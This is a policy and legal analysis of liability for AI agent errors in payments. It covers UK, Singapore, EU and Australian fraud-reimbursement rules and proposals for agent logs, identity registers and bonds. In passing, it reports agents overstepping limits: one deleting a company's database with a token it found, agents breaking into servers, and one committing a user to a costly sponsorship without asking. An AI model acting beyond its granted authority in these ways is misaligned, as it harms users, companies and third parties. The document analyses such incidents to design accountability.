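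The cost would depend on whose identity the tool provider has to check. Suppose two developers earn $200,000 a year from a tool that 40 assistant makers offer to 5,000 new users annually. Their costs might look like this:

| Yearly cost | Check every user | Check only assistant makers |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | $10,000 | $2,000 |
| Reviewing alerts, at $50 an hour | $26,000 (10 hours a week) | $5,200 (2 hours a week) |
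| Outside compliance adviser | $24,000 | $6,000 |
| Independent audit | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| **Total** | **$70,000** | **$18,200** |
| Share of revenue | 35% | 9% |

Few such developers would stay in business if they had to check every user. Even 9% is a lot for a tool that cannot do much harm. The FATF lets countries reduce duties where the risk is low, and a sensible law for agents would do the same. It could limit the full duties to tools that move money or give access to something dangerous, and exempt a company-registry lookup from them.

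### Identity checks in AI so far

Proposals for AI have mostly borrowed the identity check. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) suggested that cloud companies identify customers who buy enough computing power to train the most advanced models, keep records on them and report high-risk cases to the government. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and to report foreigners training large models that could help with cyberattacks. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement a year later.

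Identity checks suit computing power because relatively few companies sell it at the scale training requires, whereas even a single developer can publish a tool.

Some AI companies also check who uses their models. In April 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations for a government-issued identity document before they could use certain advanced models through its API. One document can verify only one organisation every 90 days, which makes it harder for a banned customer to return under another name.

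In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry group that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, announced an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The agreement resembles Section 314(b), but as a private arrangement it gives members no statutory safe harbour.

These measures mainly guard against customers with bad intentions. Railway knew who PocketOS was, but the agent still deleted the database. An identity check would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in either, because the agents belonged to OpenAI itself.

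Singapore is working on payments more directly, and in November 2026 it announced a plan to let AI agents make safe payments (Chiang, 2026, *S’pore unveils AI missions to fight financial crime, improve SME financing*). MAS will also begin a study early next year for an AI system that detects scams across the whole banking industry (Zaidi, 2026, *Singapore working towards industry-wide AI system to detect scams across banks*). A system with access to all six of the fraudster's accounts might detect the $50,000 arriving and leaving in five equal parts. It would also need the invoice to detect the assistant's mistake before any money moved.

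### Why a fine does not pay Dana

If a regulator fined Bank A for ignoring obvious signs of fraud, the money would go to the state. Dana could not sue the bank under the Bank Secrecy Act, because the Act gives victims no right to bring a claim, as a federal appeals court noted in *AmSouth Bank v. Dale* (2004). American courts have also generally refused to treat anti-money-laundering duties as a duty of care to people defrauded by a bank's customer.

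Victims sometimes recover money in other ways. Criminals in IRS cases that used the reports had to pay nearly $500 million in restitution over three years, but a victim gets restitution only if the criminal is caught and has money left. Prosecutors can also pass some forfeited assets on to victims.

FinCEN runs a faster programme that works with foreign authorities to freeze stolen money. In fiscal 2025 it handled reports of $362.6 million in losses. Its partners froze half of that, and $95.5 million went back to victims. About half the frozen money came from business email compromise, in which criminals take over or imitate a business email account, much as Dana's fraudster did.

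Victims therefore recovered about 26 cents for every dollar reported. Dana would get back about $13,200 at that rate, though her case would be far smaller than the average referral, which concerned more than $900,000. The programme can return only what is still in the fraudster's accounts. A country needs a separate reimbursement rule to make a bank refund the rest from its own money.

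## Bank-fraud reimbursement: fixed shares between independent firms

Britain has had such a rule since 7 October 2024. If a fraudster tricks a customer into sending them money, the firm that sent the payment must usually refund the customer within days, and the firm that received it must pay half of the refund. The customer does not have to prove that either firm was careless, and the two firms may never have dealt with each other.

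Banks call this authorised push payment (APP) fraud because the customer gives the instruction herself. If a thief uses her stolen password, the payment is unauthorised and older rules apply. An agent makes that distinction less clear because it can choose the account for her.

### How a refund works in Britain

Parliament told the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) to create the rule. It covers transfers within the UK over Faster Payments, which carries most instant transfers, and CHAPS, which carries large ones. Individuals, charities and very small businesses can claim. The PSR's *APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2025) sets out the process:

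1. The customer reports the fraud to the firm that holds her account. The firm can reject a claim made more than 13 months after the last payment.
2. That firm notifies the receiving firm within two hours and invites evidence, but makes the decision alone.
3. It refunds the customer within five business days. It can pause the clock while it waits for information, but must close the claim by the 35th business day.
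4. It collects half of the refund from the receiving firm, which normally has another five business days to pay.

The sending firm may deduct an excess of up to £100 and need not refund more than £85,000 per claim. In its March 2024 slides, the PSR (2024) gave the maximum as £415,000. The PSR's *Faster Payments APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2024) lists concerns about firms' solvency and investors' confidence among the factors it considered before choosing the lower figure.

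A firm can refuse to reimburse a customer who took part in the fraud or was grossly negligent. Gross negligence means a "significant degree of carelessness" in heeding a specific warning, reporting the fraud promptly, answering the firm's questions or co-operating with a report to the police. The firm must prove gross negligence. Neither the gross-negligence exception nor the excess applies to customers who were vulnerable to the fraud.

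Payment firms also had to add a right to a refund to their customers' contracts by April 2025, so customers can enforce it in court. The PSR used firms' terms to increase what they owed, unlike PocketOS's suppliers, which used their own terms to owe less.

Suppose Dana lives in Britain, the invoice is for £50,000, and she approved the forged bank details that the assistant showed her. Her bank deducts a £100 excess, refunds her £49,900, and collects half of that, £24,950, from Bank A, where the fraudster had his account. If her bank waives the excess, it refunds the full £50,000 but still collects only £24,950. The mail company, the registry company and the assistant's maker pay nothing under this rule.

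The payment company might pay nothing either. If its tool only passes instructions to Dana's bank, the bank must refund her, even if the payment company switched off a name check.

### Refunds and fraud since 2024

By the end of March 2026, firms had refunded 88% of the money lost in qualifying cases, according to the PSR (2026). Customers had made about 438,300 claims, of which 301,500 qualified. Firms closed 82% of claims within five business days. Most losses are far smaller than Dana's, and the average refund in the first quarter of 2026 was about £1,240.

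The 88% figure excludes claims that firms judged ineligible. Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), which the PSR commissioned, counts nearly all domestic scam losses and puts the refunded share at 65%, up from 54% before the rule. The share ranged from 21% to 94% between firms, although some of that variation comes from how they record claims. Complaints to the Financial Ombudsman Service equalled 1% to 2% of claims at most firms, but 4% to 13% at four firms that had not signed an earlier voluntary code.

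The trend in fraud itself is less clear. Frontier Economics estimates that losses over Faster Payments fell by about 21% from their 2023 level, or £73 million a year. But figures from UK Finance, the banks' trade association, show that scam losses rose 19% in 2025 to £576.4 million (Payment Expert, 2026). Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports a further 22% rise in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier.

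Frontier Economics dates a scam by when it happened, while UK Finance dates it by when the firm closed the claim, and victims of investment scams may take more than a year to notice. UK Finance also counts international payments and larger companies. These differences may account for the rise in 2025. They explain the 25% rise in cases in the 2026 figures less well, because about 69% of those cases were purchase scams, which people tend to notice when the goods fail to arrive. The evaluation's data stop in September 2025, so it cannot rule out that fraud has started rising again.

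The rule applied to the whole market at once, so firms under it also can't be compared with firms outside it. The best evidence that it reduced fraud comes from the firms receiving the payments, for which paying half of the refund was new. The five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their payments cut that rate by between 52% and 94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23%. Some of the difference may be chance, because unusually high rates tend to fall anyway, but chance probably doesn't fully explain drops as large as 94%.

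The main terms of the rule did not change in 2026. A roadmap from the PSR (2026) schedules a consultation for December and a decision for May 2027. The topics include claims that take longer than 35 business days and clearer guidance on gross negligence, but not AI agents. The government plans to merge the PSR into the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), but the PSR keeps its powers until Parliament passes legislation (EconoTimes, *UK Regulators Leave MoU Unchanged as Planned PSR Consolidation Awaits Primary Legislation*, 2026).

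### Careless customers, small firms and displaced fraud

Critics expected customers to take less care once they could count on a refund. Firms have rejected only about 3% of claims for carelessness, but this is weak evidence that customers have stayed careful, because firms told Frontier Economics that the exception is hard to use even against customers they consider careless. A January 2025 survey is more persuasive, as it found that only 24% of consumers knew about the rule. The rest can hardly have become careless because of it, so the objection will get a fairer test when more consumers know.

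With agents, system providers might be the ones who stop taking care. A company that makes payment assistants will know about the refund rule. If banks refund its customers and cannot recover any of the money from the company, it has less reason to add an approval step that users find annoying.

Reimbursement burdens small firms unevenly. The industry's total bill for refunds hardly changed, because fraud fell as the refunded share rose, but firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration. For most firms in the evaluation's sample, refund costs fell or rose by less than 0.5% of revenue, but for one they rose by 2.6% of revenue.

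There is also some evidence that fraud has moved elsewhere. Losses on international transfers, which the rule does not cover, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Scams involving payments to cryptocurrency exchanges grew from about £59 million to £153 million, but that growth began well before the rule took effect.

Frontier Economics initially estimates that the reimbursement rule brings a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million a year. If the rule caused the whole rise in international fraud, and if scams that take longer to come to light fell as much as the others, the estimate ranges from a loss of £4 million to a gain of £8 million. The firm still thinks the true figure is positive, because fraud would probably have grown without the rule. Both estimates are small compared with the £249.6 million that victims got back in a year, so the case for the rule depends mostly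 on whether banks should bear these losses instead of their customers.

### Singapore's fixed order

Singapore chose a narrower scheme. Its Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since 16 December 2024, does not split the loss. The whole of it falls on the first party in this order that failed a listed duty:

1. **The bank or payment firm.** For example, it must send alerts about outgoing payments in real time, block high-risk activities for 12 hours after a customer activates a new digital security token, and let customers freeze their own accounts at any hour.
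2. **The telecoms company.** It must block text messages that contain known phishing links, and accept messages that show a sender's name only from authorised distributors.
3. **The customer**, if both companies did what the framework requires.

The framework covers phishing, in which a customer enters her details on a fake website and the fraudster uses them to make a payment she never authorised. It does not cover payments that victims make themselves. Dana would get nothing in the invoice example, because the fraudster stole no password and her own assistant sent the money.

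Suppose instead that a text message links to a fake bank page. The assistant opens it and types in Dana's login, and the fraudster transfers S$50,000. If the framework applies when software enters the details, which is uncertain, the outcomes would be:

| Finding | Bank pays | Telecoms company pays | Dana bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank sent no alert, and the telecoms company let through a known phishing link | S$50,000 | Nothing | Nothing |
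| Only the telecoms company failed | Nothing | S$50,000 | Nothing |
| Neither failed | Nothing | Nothing | S$50,000 |

Singapore's duties are specific enough for an investigator to check from records. But a firm that has carried them out has little reason to do more, and the telecoms company pays nothing if the bank has also failed in its duties. A British firm pays even if it took every recommended precaution, so it has a reason to look for any measure that prevents fraud. However, it saves only half of any loss it prevents, the same weakness that fixed shares created for two strictly liable companies.

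A short list of duties might suit agents, even though Singapore's scheme excludes authorised payments. A duty to ask the user before paying a new account is about as easy to check as a duty to send an alert. In the original invoice example, the assistant asked Dana nothing, so its maker would have failed that duty and owed her the whole $50,000.

### Making online platforms responsible

Many scams begin outside the banks. In the first half of 2026, 58% of British cases started on online platforms and 16% through telecoms networks, and each channel accounted for a third of the losses. UK Finance wants these companies to have stronger duties and perhaps to help pay for fraud prevention. Banks would benefit from that, but their complaint has some merit, because under the British rule the company that carried the fraudster's message pays nothing. Dana's mail company is in the same position.

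Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which became law in February 2025, lets the government impose duties on banks, telecoms companies and certain digital platforms. Companies in a designated sector must take reasonable steps to prevent, detect, report, disrupt and respond to scams. A victim gets compensation only from a company that failed in its duties, so there is no automatic refund or fixed split of the loss between companies. Fines for serious breaches can exceed A$50 million.

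Australia plans for a single complaints body to deal with all the regulated companies involved in a scam and divide the cost of compensation among them. That arrangement would have helped PocketOS, which might otherwise have needed three separate proceedings.

EU negotiators agreed on new payment rules in November 2025. Under them, a bank must refund a customer deceived by a fraudster posing as the bank. An online platform that knew about the fraudulent content and failed to remove it must then compensate the bank. The victim deals only with her bank, which has the expertise and money to pursue the platform. Dana could not use this refund rule because her fraudster posed as a builder.

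Since October 2025, payment firms in the euro area have had to compare the payee's name with the name on the account before a transfer. If a firm fails to do this and the money goes to the wrong account as a result, the firm must refund the payer. In the version of Dana's case where the payment company switched off its name check, she could recover the full amount from that company if she were in the euro area and the check would have shown a mismatch.

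### Did Dana authorise the payment?

The British rule protects a customer whom somebody deceived into authorising a payment. When Dana approved the forged details herself, she clearly met that condition. In the original example, she told the assistant to pay her builder and saw nothing more, so it was the assistant that the invoice misled. A court or ombudsman could classify the payment in three ways:

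| View of the payment | What follows in Britain | How the £50,000 falls |
|---|---|---|
| Dana authorised it because of the fraud | The APP rule applies | Dana £100, her bank £24,950, Bank A £24,950 |
| The assistant exceeded her authority, so she did not authorise it | Her bank must normally refund her by the end of the next business day | Her bank bears all of it, or all but £35 |
| She authorised it, but nobody deceived *her* | Neither refund rule applies | Dana bears all of it |

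The first view seems the most sensible. Dana meant to pay her builder and a fraudster diverted the money, which is what the rule is for. A customer should not lose her protection because the forgery fooled her assistant instead of her. But the rule refers to deceiving the consumer, and nobody appears to have tested whether that covers deceiving the consumer's agent.

The second view gives her the most protection, since the £85,000 cap does not apply to unauthorised payments. But, oddly, her bank would bear the loss alone, even though Bank A gave the fraudster an account. Her bank would also try to avoid paying, and could argue that she broke its terms through gross negligence by giving software her login.

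Malcolm Dowden, a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *‘High’ priority to establish agentic payment protocols, says UK Treasury* (2026), expects disputes to depend on whether an agent exceeded the payer's authority, either by making something up or by pursuing its goal too eagerly. Before deciding who is liable in Dana's case, somebody has to settle whether the instruction "pay my builder" included "at whatever account the latest email gives".

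The gap is wider when there is no fraudster. If the assistant confuses two builders in Dana's contacts and pays the wrong one, the APP rule does not apply. Unless the payment counts as unauthorised, her bank only has to make reasonable efforts to get the money back.

Under the British rule, customers should heed a specific warning from their bank, but an agent may receive the warning and carry on without showing it to them. It would be hard to call Dana grossly negligent for ignoring a warning she never saw, but much easier if she had told the assistant to dismiss all warnings.

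American law may be harsher. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 limits consumers' losses from many unauthorised transfers, but the Consumer Bankers Association, an American trade group, found that it is uncertain how the Act applies to agents (CBA). Under the Act's implementing rules, a consumer who gives someone access to her account is generally liable if that person exceeds her instructions, until she tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. Dana would probably bear the loss if the assistant counts as such a person. She would probably also bear it if the assistant is only a tool, as the Ninth Circuit held under a different statute in Perplexity's case, because she would then have made the transfer herself.

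### What regulators and card networks have said

Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, raised the same question in a speech in July 2026. A person who appoints a human agent is normally responsible only while the agent stays within their remit. Bailey suggested that if an AI agent is merely a tool, the person using it might be "fully liable for all that is done and not done", and asked whether the law should work that way.

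In the same month, HM Treasury (2026) asked whether the rules on consent, authentication and liability for unauthorised payments need to change for agents. Existing regulations require a customer's explicit consent to a payment, but according to Payment Expert (2026), consent and liability remain unresolved when an agent starts one. The recommendations of the FCA's *The Mills Review*, a study of AI in retail finance also published in July, include clear liability rules and mandates approved in advance by the customer (Payment Expert, 2026). By October the FCA was planning a framework for agents' identity, delegated authority and accountability (PYMNTS, *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance*, 2026). None of these documents yet specifies who would pay Dana.

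The British competition authority confirmed in March 2026 that existing consumer law applies to purchases made through agents, according to The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*.

Card networks already have private rules for deciding who bears the loss from a disputed payment. If a customer disputes a charge, her card issuer can reverse it and take the money from the merchant's bank, which takes it from the merchant. If the merchant has vanished, its bank bears the loss. When a thief uses stolen card details online, the merchant usually bears the loss. But if the issuer had confirmed the cardholder's identity, for instance with a code sent to her phone, the issuer normally bears it instead.

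Visa and Mastercard announced programmes for agent payments in April 2025. The programmes give an agent a token, a substitute for the card number that works only within limits the user has set. A token makes it easier to prove that Dana let the assistant spend money, so it could weaken a claim that she never authorised a purchase, but it should not affect a claim that she never received what she paid for.

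Dana paid by bank transfer, so she cannot use the card system. If the forged invoice had led to a card payment page, she could have complained that the building work was never done. The fraudster's bank would probably have borne the loss, much as Bank A bears half of it under the British rule. Both systems give the firm that let the fraudster receive money a reason to check him first.

### Why the rule is hard to copy for agent tools

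The British rule works without an investigation into fault because the payment industry already has several things that the market for agent tools lacks:

| What the rule relies on | In UK payments | Among agent tools |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed members | A firm needs permission to offer accounts | A single developer can publish a tool |
| A common payment system | Faster Payments and CHAPS have rules that bind every participant | The Model Context Protocol standardises messages but imposes no duty to pay anyone |
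| A loss that is easy to measure | The amount of the transfer | Possibly lost photographs, leaked documents or a weekend's bookings |
| An enforcer | The PSR, with an ombudsman for complaints | No equivalent |

The equal split also depends on every transfer having a sending and a receiving side, either of which could have stopped it. The services an agent combines don't form such pairs. If the four companies behind Dana's payment shared her loss equally, each would pay $12,500, including the blameless registry company. One such claim would take more than 6% of the $200,000 annual revenue of the two developers in the earlier example. They might sensibly block all agents, or at least those that can also make payments.

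A rule could instead add only the system provider to the two payment firms that share the reimbursement, leaving out the tool providers. Dana would still get her refund from her bank, which could then claim a share from the assistant's maker if the maker had omitted an approval step. That would also restore some of the maker's incentive to be careful.

Payment firms may be able to introduce this without a new law. Card networks bind merchants through contracts with the merchants' banks, even though most merchants have never negotiated with Visa or Mastercard. Similarly, a payment firm could refuse credentials to any assistant whose maker will not accept a share of misdirected payments. The maker of a large assistant might choose a less demanding payment firm, so the condition would work better as a rule for the whole payment system. It would not help in a case like PocketOS, where an agent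 deleted a database, because that does not require a payment firm's permission.

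## Proposals to record every handoff and identify every agent

A bank can refund Dana without knowing why her assistant paid the wrong account. But to recover part of that refund from the assistant's maker, the bank has to show what happened between the companies. PocketOS would have to do the same if it sued over its deleted database.

### Who holds which record

In the original invoice example, each party would probably hold a different piece of the evidence:

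| Party | Likely record | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Mail company | The search and the message it returned | What the assistant did with the message |
| Registry company | A query about the builder's company and the answer | Which user or payment the query was for |
| Payment company | The amount, account, time and credential | Where the account number came from |
| Model developer | The text that went into and came out of the model, unless it has deleted this | Whether the tools did what the model asked |
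| System provider | Perhaps the whole task, if the assistant ran on its computers | Perhaps everything, if the assistant ran on Dana's laptop |
| Dana | Her request and the forged invoice in her inbox | Every step in between |

Anti-money-laundering standards tell financial firms to keep transaction records for at least five years. The mail and registry companies may delete theirs much sooner.

If the system provider kept no log, a court could still see that the mail company returned the invoice and that a payment to the account on it followed seconds later. From this it could infer where the account number came from. But it could not tell whether the registry's answer affected the payment, or which version of the assistant was running. The registry might have answered thousands of queries from the same assistant that hour, with nothing to link any of them to Dana.

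If Dana had given the assistant her own login, the court might not know whether she or the assistant made the payment. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, warns that an agent using a person's credentials looks the same as that person in every audit log.

### A log for every handoff and an owner for every agent

Srinivasan sees this lack of traceability as the core of the liability problem. She proposes that regulators require a log entry whenever one agent hands work to another. Each entry would record which agent acted, who developed it, what instructions it received and what it produced.

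Who was at fault can depend on the instructions. Suppose Dana's assistant passed the invoice to another company's checking agent, and that agent replied "genuine". If the assistant asked only whether the builder's company existed, the reply was correct and the assistant misused it. If it asked whether the bank details belonged to the builder, the checking agent was wrong.

However, Dana's mail, registry and payment tools are not agents, so a rule for handoffs between agents would miss all three. To include them, the rule would also have to cover tool calls, which would mean keeping far more records.

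Srinivasan also wants a verifiable identity that links each agent to its developer, because a log is little use if nobody can trace its agents to a company. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes linking each agent, including those created by other agents, to its owner's verified legal identity. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes giving an agent a short-lived identity tied to its current code and model. That would show which version handled Dana's invoice, even if the system provider updated the assistant the next day.

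Identity checks work less well when an agent uses somebody else's credential. PocketOS's agent sent Railway a valid token that it had found in a file. *Back to the Future*, an article from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains that anyone who holds such a token can use it, and points to tokens that work only with a secret key. With one of those, the agent would also have needed the key, though it might have found that on the same computer.

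Srinivasan suggests presuming that the coordinating agent's developer is mainly responsible. This would encourage logging even without a separate duty to log, because a developer with no log would have little evidence to rebut the presumption. In the example with the checking agent, the assistant's developer could rebut it by producing the instruction and the wrong answer.

### Yao's four questions

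Yao would make the log of the whole interaction the main evidence. It would contain the user's inputs, the agent's outputs and intermediate reasoning, its tool calls and any changes in the system's state, all with times. A court would use it to classify the harmful step by asking four questions. For Dana's payment, the answers would be:

1. **Did the user set an overall goal?** Yes, Dana wanted to pay her builder.
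2. **Do subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step?** Yes, finding an invoice and paying it is an ordinary way to pay a builder.
3. **Was the step within the agent's declared abilities and permissions?** Yes, if she had let it make payments of this size.
4. **Did it cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation?** Yes, the payment was large and hard to reverse.

The assistant chose how to pursue the goal Dana gave it. Yao compares this to hiring an independent contractor, whose methods the client is generally not liable for. Responsibility would normally fall on the company that gave the assistant so much freedom, here the system provider.

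If nothing connected the user's goal to the harmful step, Yao would call the step "autonomous drift" and make the developer strictly liable. In PocketOS's case, the agent deleted the volume to fix a problem with its task, so Yao would probably treat the deletion as an unauthorised way of pursuing an authorised goal, even though it looks like drift. If the user had controlled every step, the AI would be an ordinary tool, and the usual rules on defects and warnings would apply.

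Yao tests the approach on a reported case from March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Yao thinks a general request for access should not authorise a five-figure commitment, but that a user who knowingly gave an agent unlimited spending authority could share the blame.

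Yao also proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard with four requirements. An agent should:

- describe a high-risk action and get confirmation before taking it;
- show the sources and uncertainty behind its recommendations;
- check during a long task that it is still pursuing the user's goal;
- keep logs that reveal tampering.

A court could check for these features without judging whether the model's output was reasonable. Dana's assistant didn't ask her anything, so it failed the confirmation requirement. Yao acknowledges that nobody has tested the standard on users, who may get used to approving everything.

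The framework is much less useful for settling disputes between tool providers, because its questions concern the relationship between the user and the agent. The answers for Dana would be the same whether or not the payment company had switched off its name check. In the Davos case, Yao says the developer, tool provider or deployer may be liable for the lack of spending limits, but gives no way to divide the loss among them. A court could use the log as evidence against the payment company, but would have to judge the company's conduct under ordinary negligence law.

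### Certificates, bonds and control of a layer

Zhang and Xu, who would give certified agents a right of access to platforms, require those agents to log their authorisations, their access to the account, the times of their actions, the user's confirmations, unusual outcomes and the platform's responses. They also suggest who should be responsible for what:

| Party | Main responsibilities |
|---|---|
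| Agent provider, which here means the system provider | Actions outside the user's authority, unsafe automation, missing logs |
| Host platform, which here means a tool provider | Refusing certified agents arbitrarily, careless login or interface security |
| Account holder | Malicious instructions, knowingly overriding required warnings |
| Certifier | Grossly negligent or corrupt reviews |

Zhang and Xu would also require extra confirmation before an irreversible transfer. This would help Dana only if the request showed where the account number came from, because she would probably approve a request with only the words "Pay your builder $50,000?"

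The division of duties is based on a case with one agent and one platform. It does not specify how the mail and payment companies should share a loss. A missing name check also may not count as carelessness in securing an interface.

Providers of high-risk agents might have to buy insurance or post a bond before certification. A $1 million bond would cover 20 losses like Dana's, but if a faulty update misdirected 200 such payments, each victim would get only $5,000. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an independent AI overseer decide whether an agent acted maliciously or negligently, and the bond could then go automatically to the victim. That would be quick, but the company would reasonably want a chance to appeal before the money is paid out.

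The "Autonomy Under Law Architecture" from Blycha and colleagues starts with a public register that would link every agent that does anything consequential to an identified person or company and to documents that define its authority. Before each action, software would check it against those documents and allow it, refuse it or refer it to a person. Existing protocols can establish that an agent has technical permission to use a tool, but not whose legal authority it is acting under.

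In this scheme, an AI system is a stack of layers, from the computers it runs on to the records of its conduct. The register would show who holds each layer, and whoever controls a layer would be liable for its failures. Being recorded as the system's owner would not make a customer responsible for a model the customer cannot change.

This rule works well if one layer fails. In the original invoice example no tool failed, so the rule would help Dana only if coordinating the tools counted as a layer. The system provider would usually control that layer, though it might blame the model for relying on the invoice. Blycha and colleagues say they have not examined how a recorded authority affects liability to third parties, so the builder's position remains unclear.

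### What exists, and what the law requires

Srinivasan wrote in June 2026 that the technology was available but no law required its use. That still seems right for an assistant like Dana's. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically and companies to keep the logs they control for at least six months, but these duties do not apply yet and would probably not cover Dana's assistant. The Act also provides for a database of high-risk systems, but Blycha and colleagues point out that it lists a system and its provider without linking the system's actions to that entry.

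In the United States, NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026 (National Law Review, *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026). A related NIST proposal, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), would link each action to the agent that took it and each agent to its user. It would also track where prompts and data came from, information missing from the payment company's record.

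However, the project would start with agents inside organisations and leave out external agents from untrusted sources, which, for the payment company, may include Dana's assistant. The proposal drew more than 600 responses, but in November *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) still described the project as planned. It is meant to produce a non-binding practice guide.

In October, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which lists ten voluntary practices for handling incidents, including collecting and keeping evidence and coordinating with the people affected. It is mainly for organisations that train or test powerful agents, so it is more relevant to OpenAI's break-in than to Dana's payment.

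OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, already offers a way to follow one request through many programs. Each step creates a record with its start and end times, and a shared trace number connects the records. Srinivasan notes that the project has published conventions for recording agents' actions, tool calls and decision points. Recording the content of messages is optional because it may be sensitive, so a trace could show that the assistant called the payment tool but omit the account number. No general law requires companies to use these conventions or to pass the trace number on. If the registry company dropped the number, its record would be hard to match to Dana's task.

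Singapore launched its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. Srinivasan describes it as the first government framework specifically for agents. The framework is voluntary, so a company that keeps no handoff records does not break the law by ignoring it.

### Privacy, secrets, cost and false records

A complete log of Dana's task would contain her emails, her builder's name and several bank details. A company that stored millions of such logs would be an attractive target for thieves.

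Companies could reduce this risk by leaving the content where it is and logging only a fingerprint, a short code that a program calculates from the data. Anyone with the invoice could recalculate the code and confirm that the assistant had read that invoice, but the code would not reveal the text. Short data need more protection because a computer can quickly try every possible value. An eight-digit account number, for example, has only 100 million. Adding a long, secret random number to the data before calculating the code prevents this.

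System providers may also want to hide their instructions from competitors, and payment companies may not want fraudsters to learn how their checks work. A log can name the version of the instructions without reproducing them. If a case needs the full text, a judge can restrict who sees it, as the EU's product liability rules allow. The judge's power is less help to a victim who wants to settle a small claim without going to court.

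The cost objection is strongest for small companies. The OpenID Foundation warned NIST that teams cut corners when security requirements are too burdensome (*OIDF responds to NIST on AI agent security*). Storage is cheap. A company that logs 10 million handoffs a day at one kilobyte each collects 3,650 gigabytes in a year, which would cost $73 a month to store at two cents per gigabyte a month. Writing the software, protecting the logs and answering requests for them would cost much more. Zhang and Xu want lighter requirements for tasks such as comparing products and stricter ones for payments, which would remove most of the burden from a registry lookup.

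The most serious objection is that the company most likely to be liable may control the evidence. Tomašev and colleagues recommend including each entry's fingerprint in the next, so that changing an old entry breaks the chain. But this does not reveal an entry that was false from the start, and a company with the only copy could rewrite the whole chain. It would be safer for both sides of a handoff to sign each record and keep a copy. If the system provider claimed that it had sent a warning with Dana's payment, the payment company's copy could show otherwise. The two companies would usually have opposing interests in a lawsuit, so they would have little reason to agree on a false version.

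Yao would also let courts treat missing or selectively kept logs as evidence of a defective design, or make the company that controlled the logs disprove the claim. American federal courts have narrower powers. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court may presume that lost electronic evidence was unfavourable to a party only if that party intended to deprive the other side of it. The rule covers evidence that a party should have preserved for a lawsuit, so it does not apply to a company that never created a log, whereas a legal duty to keep logs would.

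### A minimal record for Dana's payment

Suppose the payment company had switched off its name check. A short record of the assistant's request to that company could look like this:

| Field | Entry | Legal question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Task and step | Task 58213, step 3, after the mail and registry steps | Which companies took part, and whom might Dana sue? |
| Time | Sent 10:04:07, received 10:04:08 | What could each company have known by then, for example from earlier fraud reports? |
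| Sender | System provider's legal name; versions of the assistant and model | Who answers for the agent, and which version should experts test? |
| Receiver | Payment company's legal name; version of the tool | Who accepted the request? |
| Authority | Dana's permission to pay her builder up to $50,000 that day | Did she authorise this payment? |
| Request | $50,000, the builder's name, the account number | Did the payment company do what the assistant asked? |
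| Source of key data | Account number from an email in step 1; no other confirmation | Where did the error enter, and which check would have stopped it? |
| Checks | Name check off | Did a company omit a reasonable precaution? |
| Approval | None requested | Was the system provider careless, and was Dana partly at fault? |
| Result | $50,000 sent | How much did she lose, and in how many payments? |
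| Proof | Both companies' signatures; fingerprint of the previous record | Can the court trust this record? |

The authority and approval fields separate what Dana wanted from what the assistant did. Two industry coalitions asked NIST to support this distinction, according to Kotz in *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*. If she had approved the payment, the record would need to include what she saw on the screen. NIST warns that people who get too many requests start clicking "allow" without thinking, so a click alone would be weak evidence that she was careless.

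The source field could also change what the payment company owes Dana. If the company receives a note that the account number came from an unconfirmed email, it can no longer say it couldn't have known, so it may prefer not to receive the note. The assistant could encrypt the field so that only a court could read it. This would protect Dana's privacy but give the payment company no chance to stop the transfer. For large payments to new accounts, the payment company should be able to read the field.

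Dana would also need a right to obtain the records. With the task number, she could ask each company for its copy. Her builder would not have the number. Neither would cloud provider Z in the Singapore case, because an agent that breaks into a server is unlikely to identify itself. For victims without the number, the law would have to require the system provider to search its own logs once they had reasonable grounds to suspect that provider's agent.
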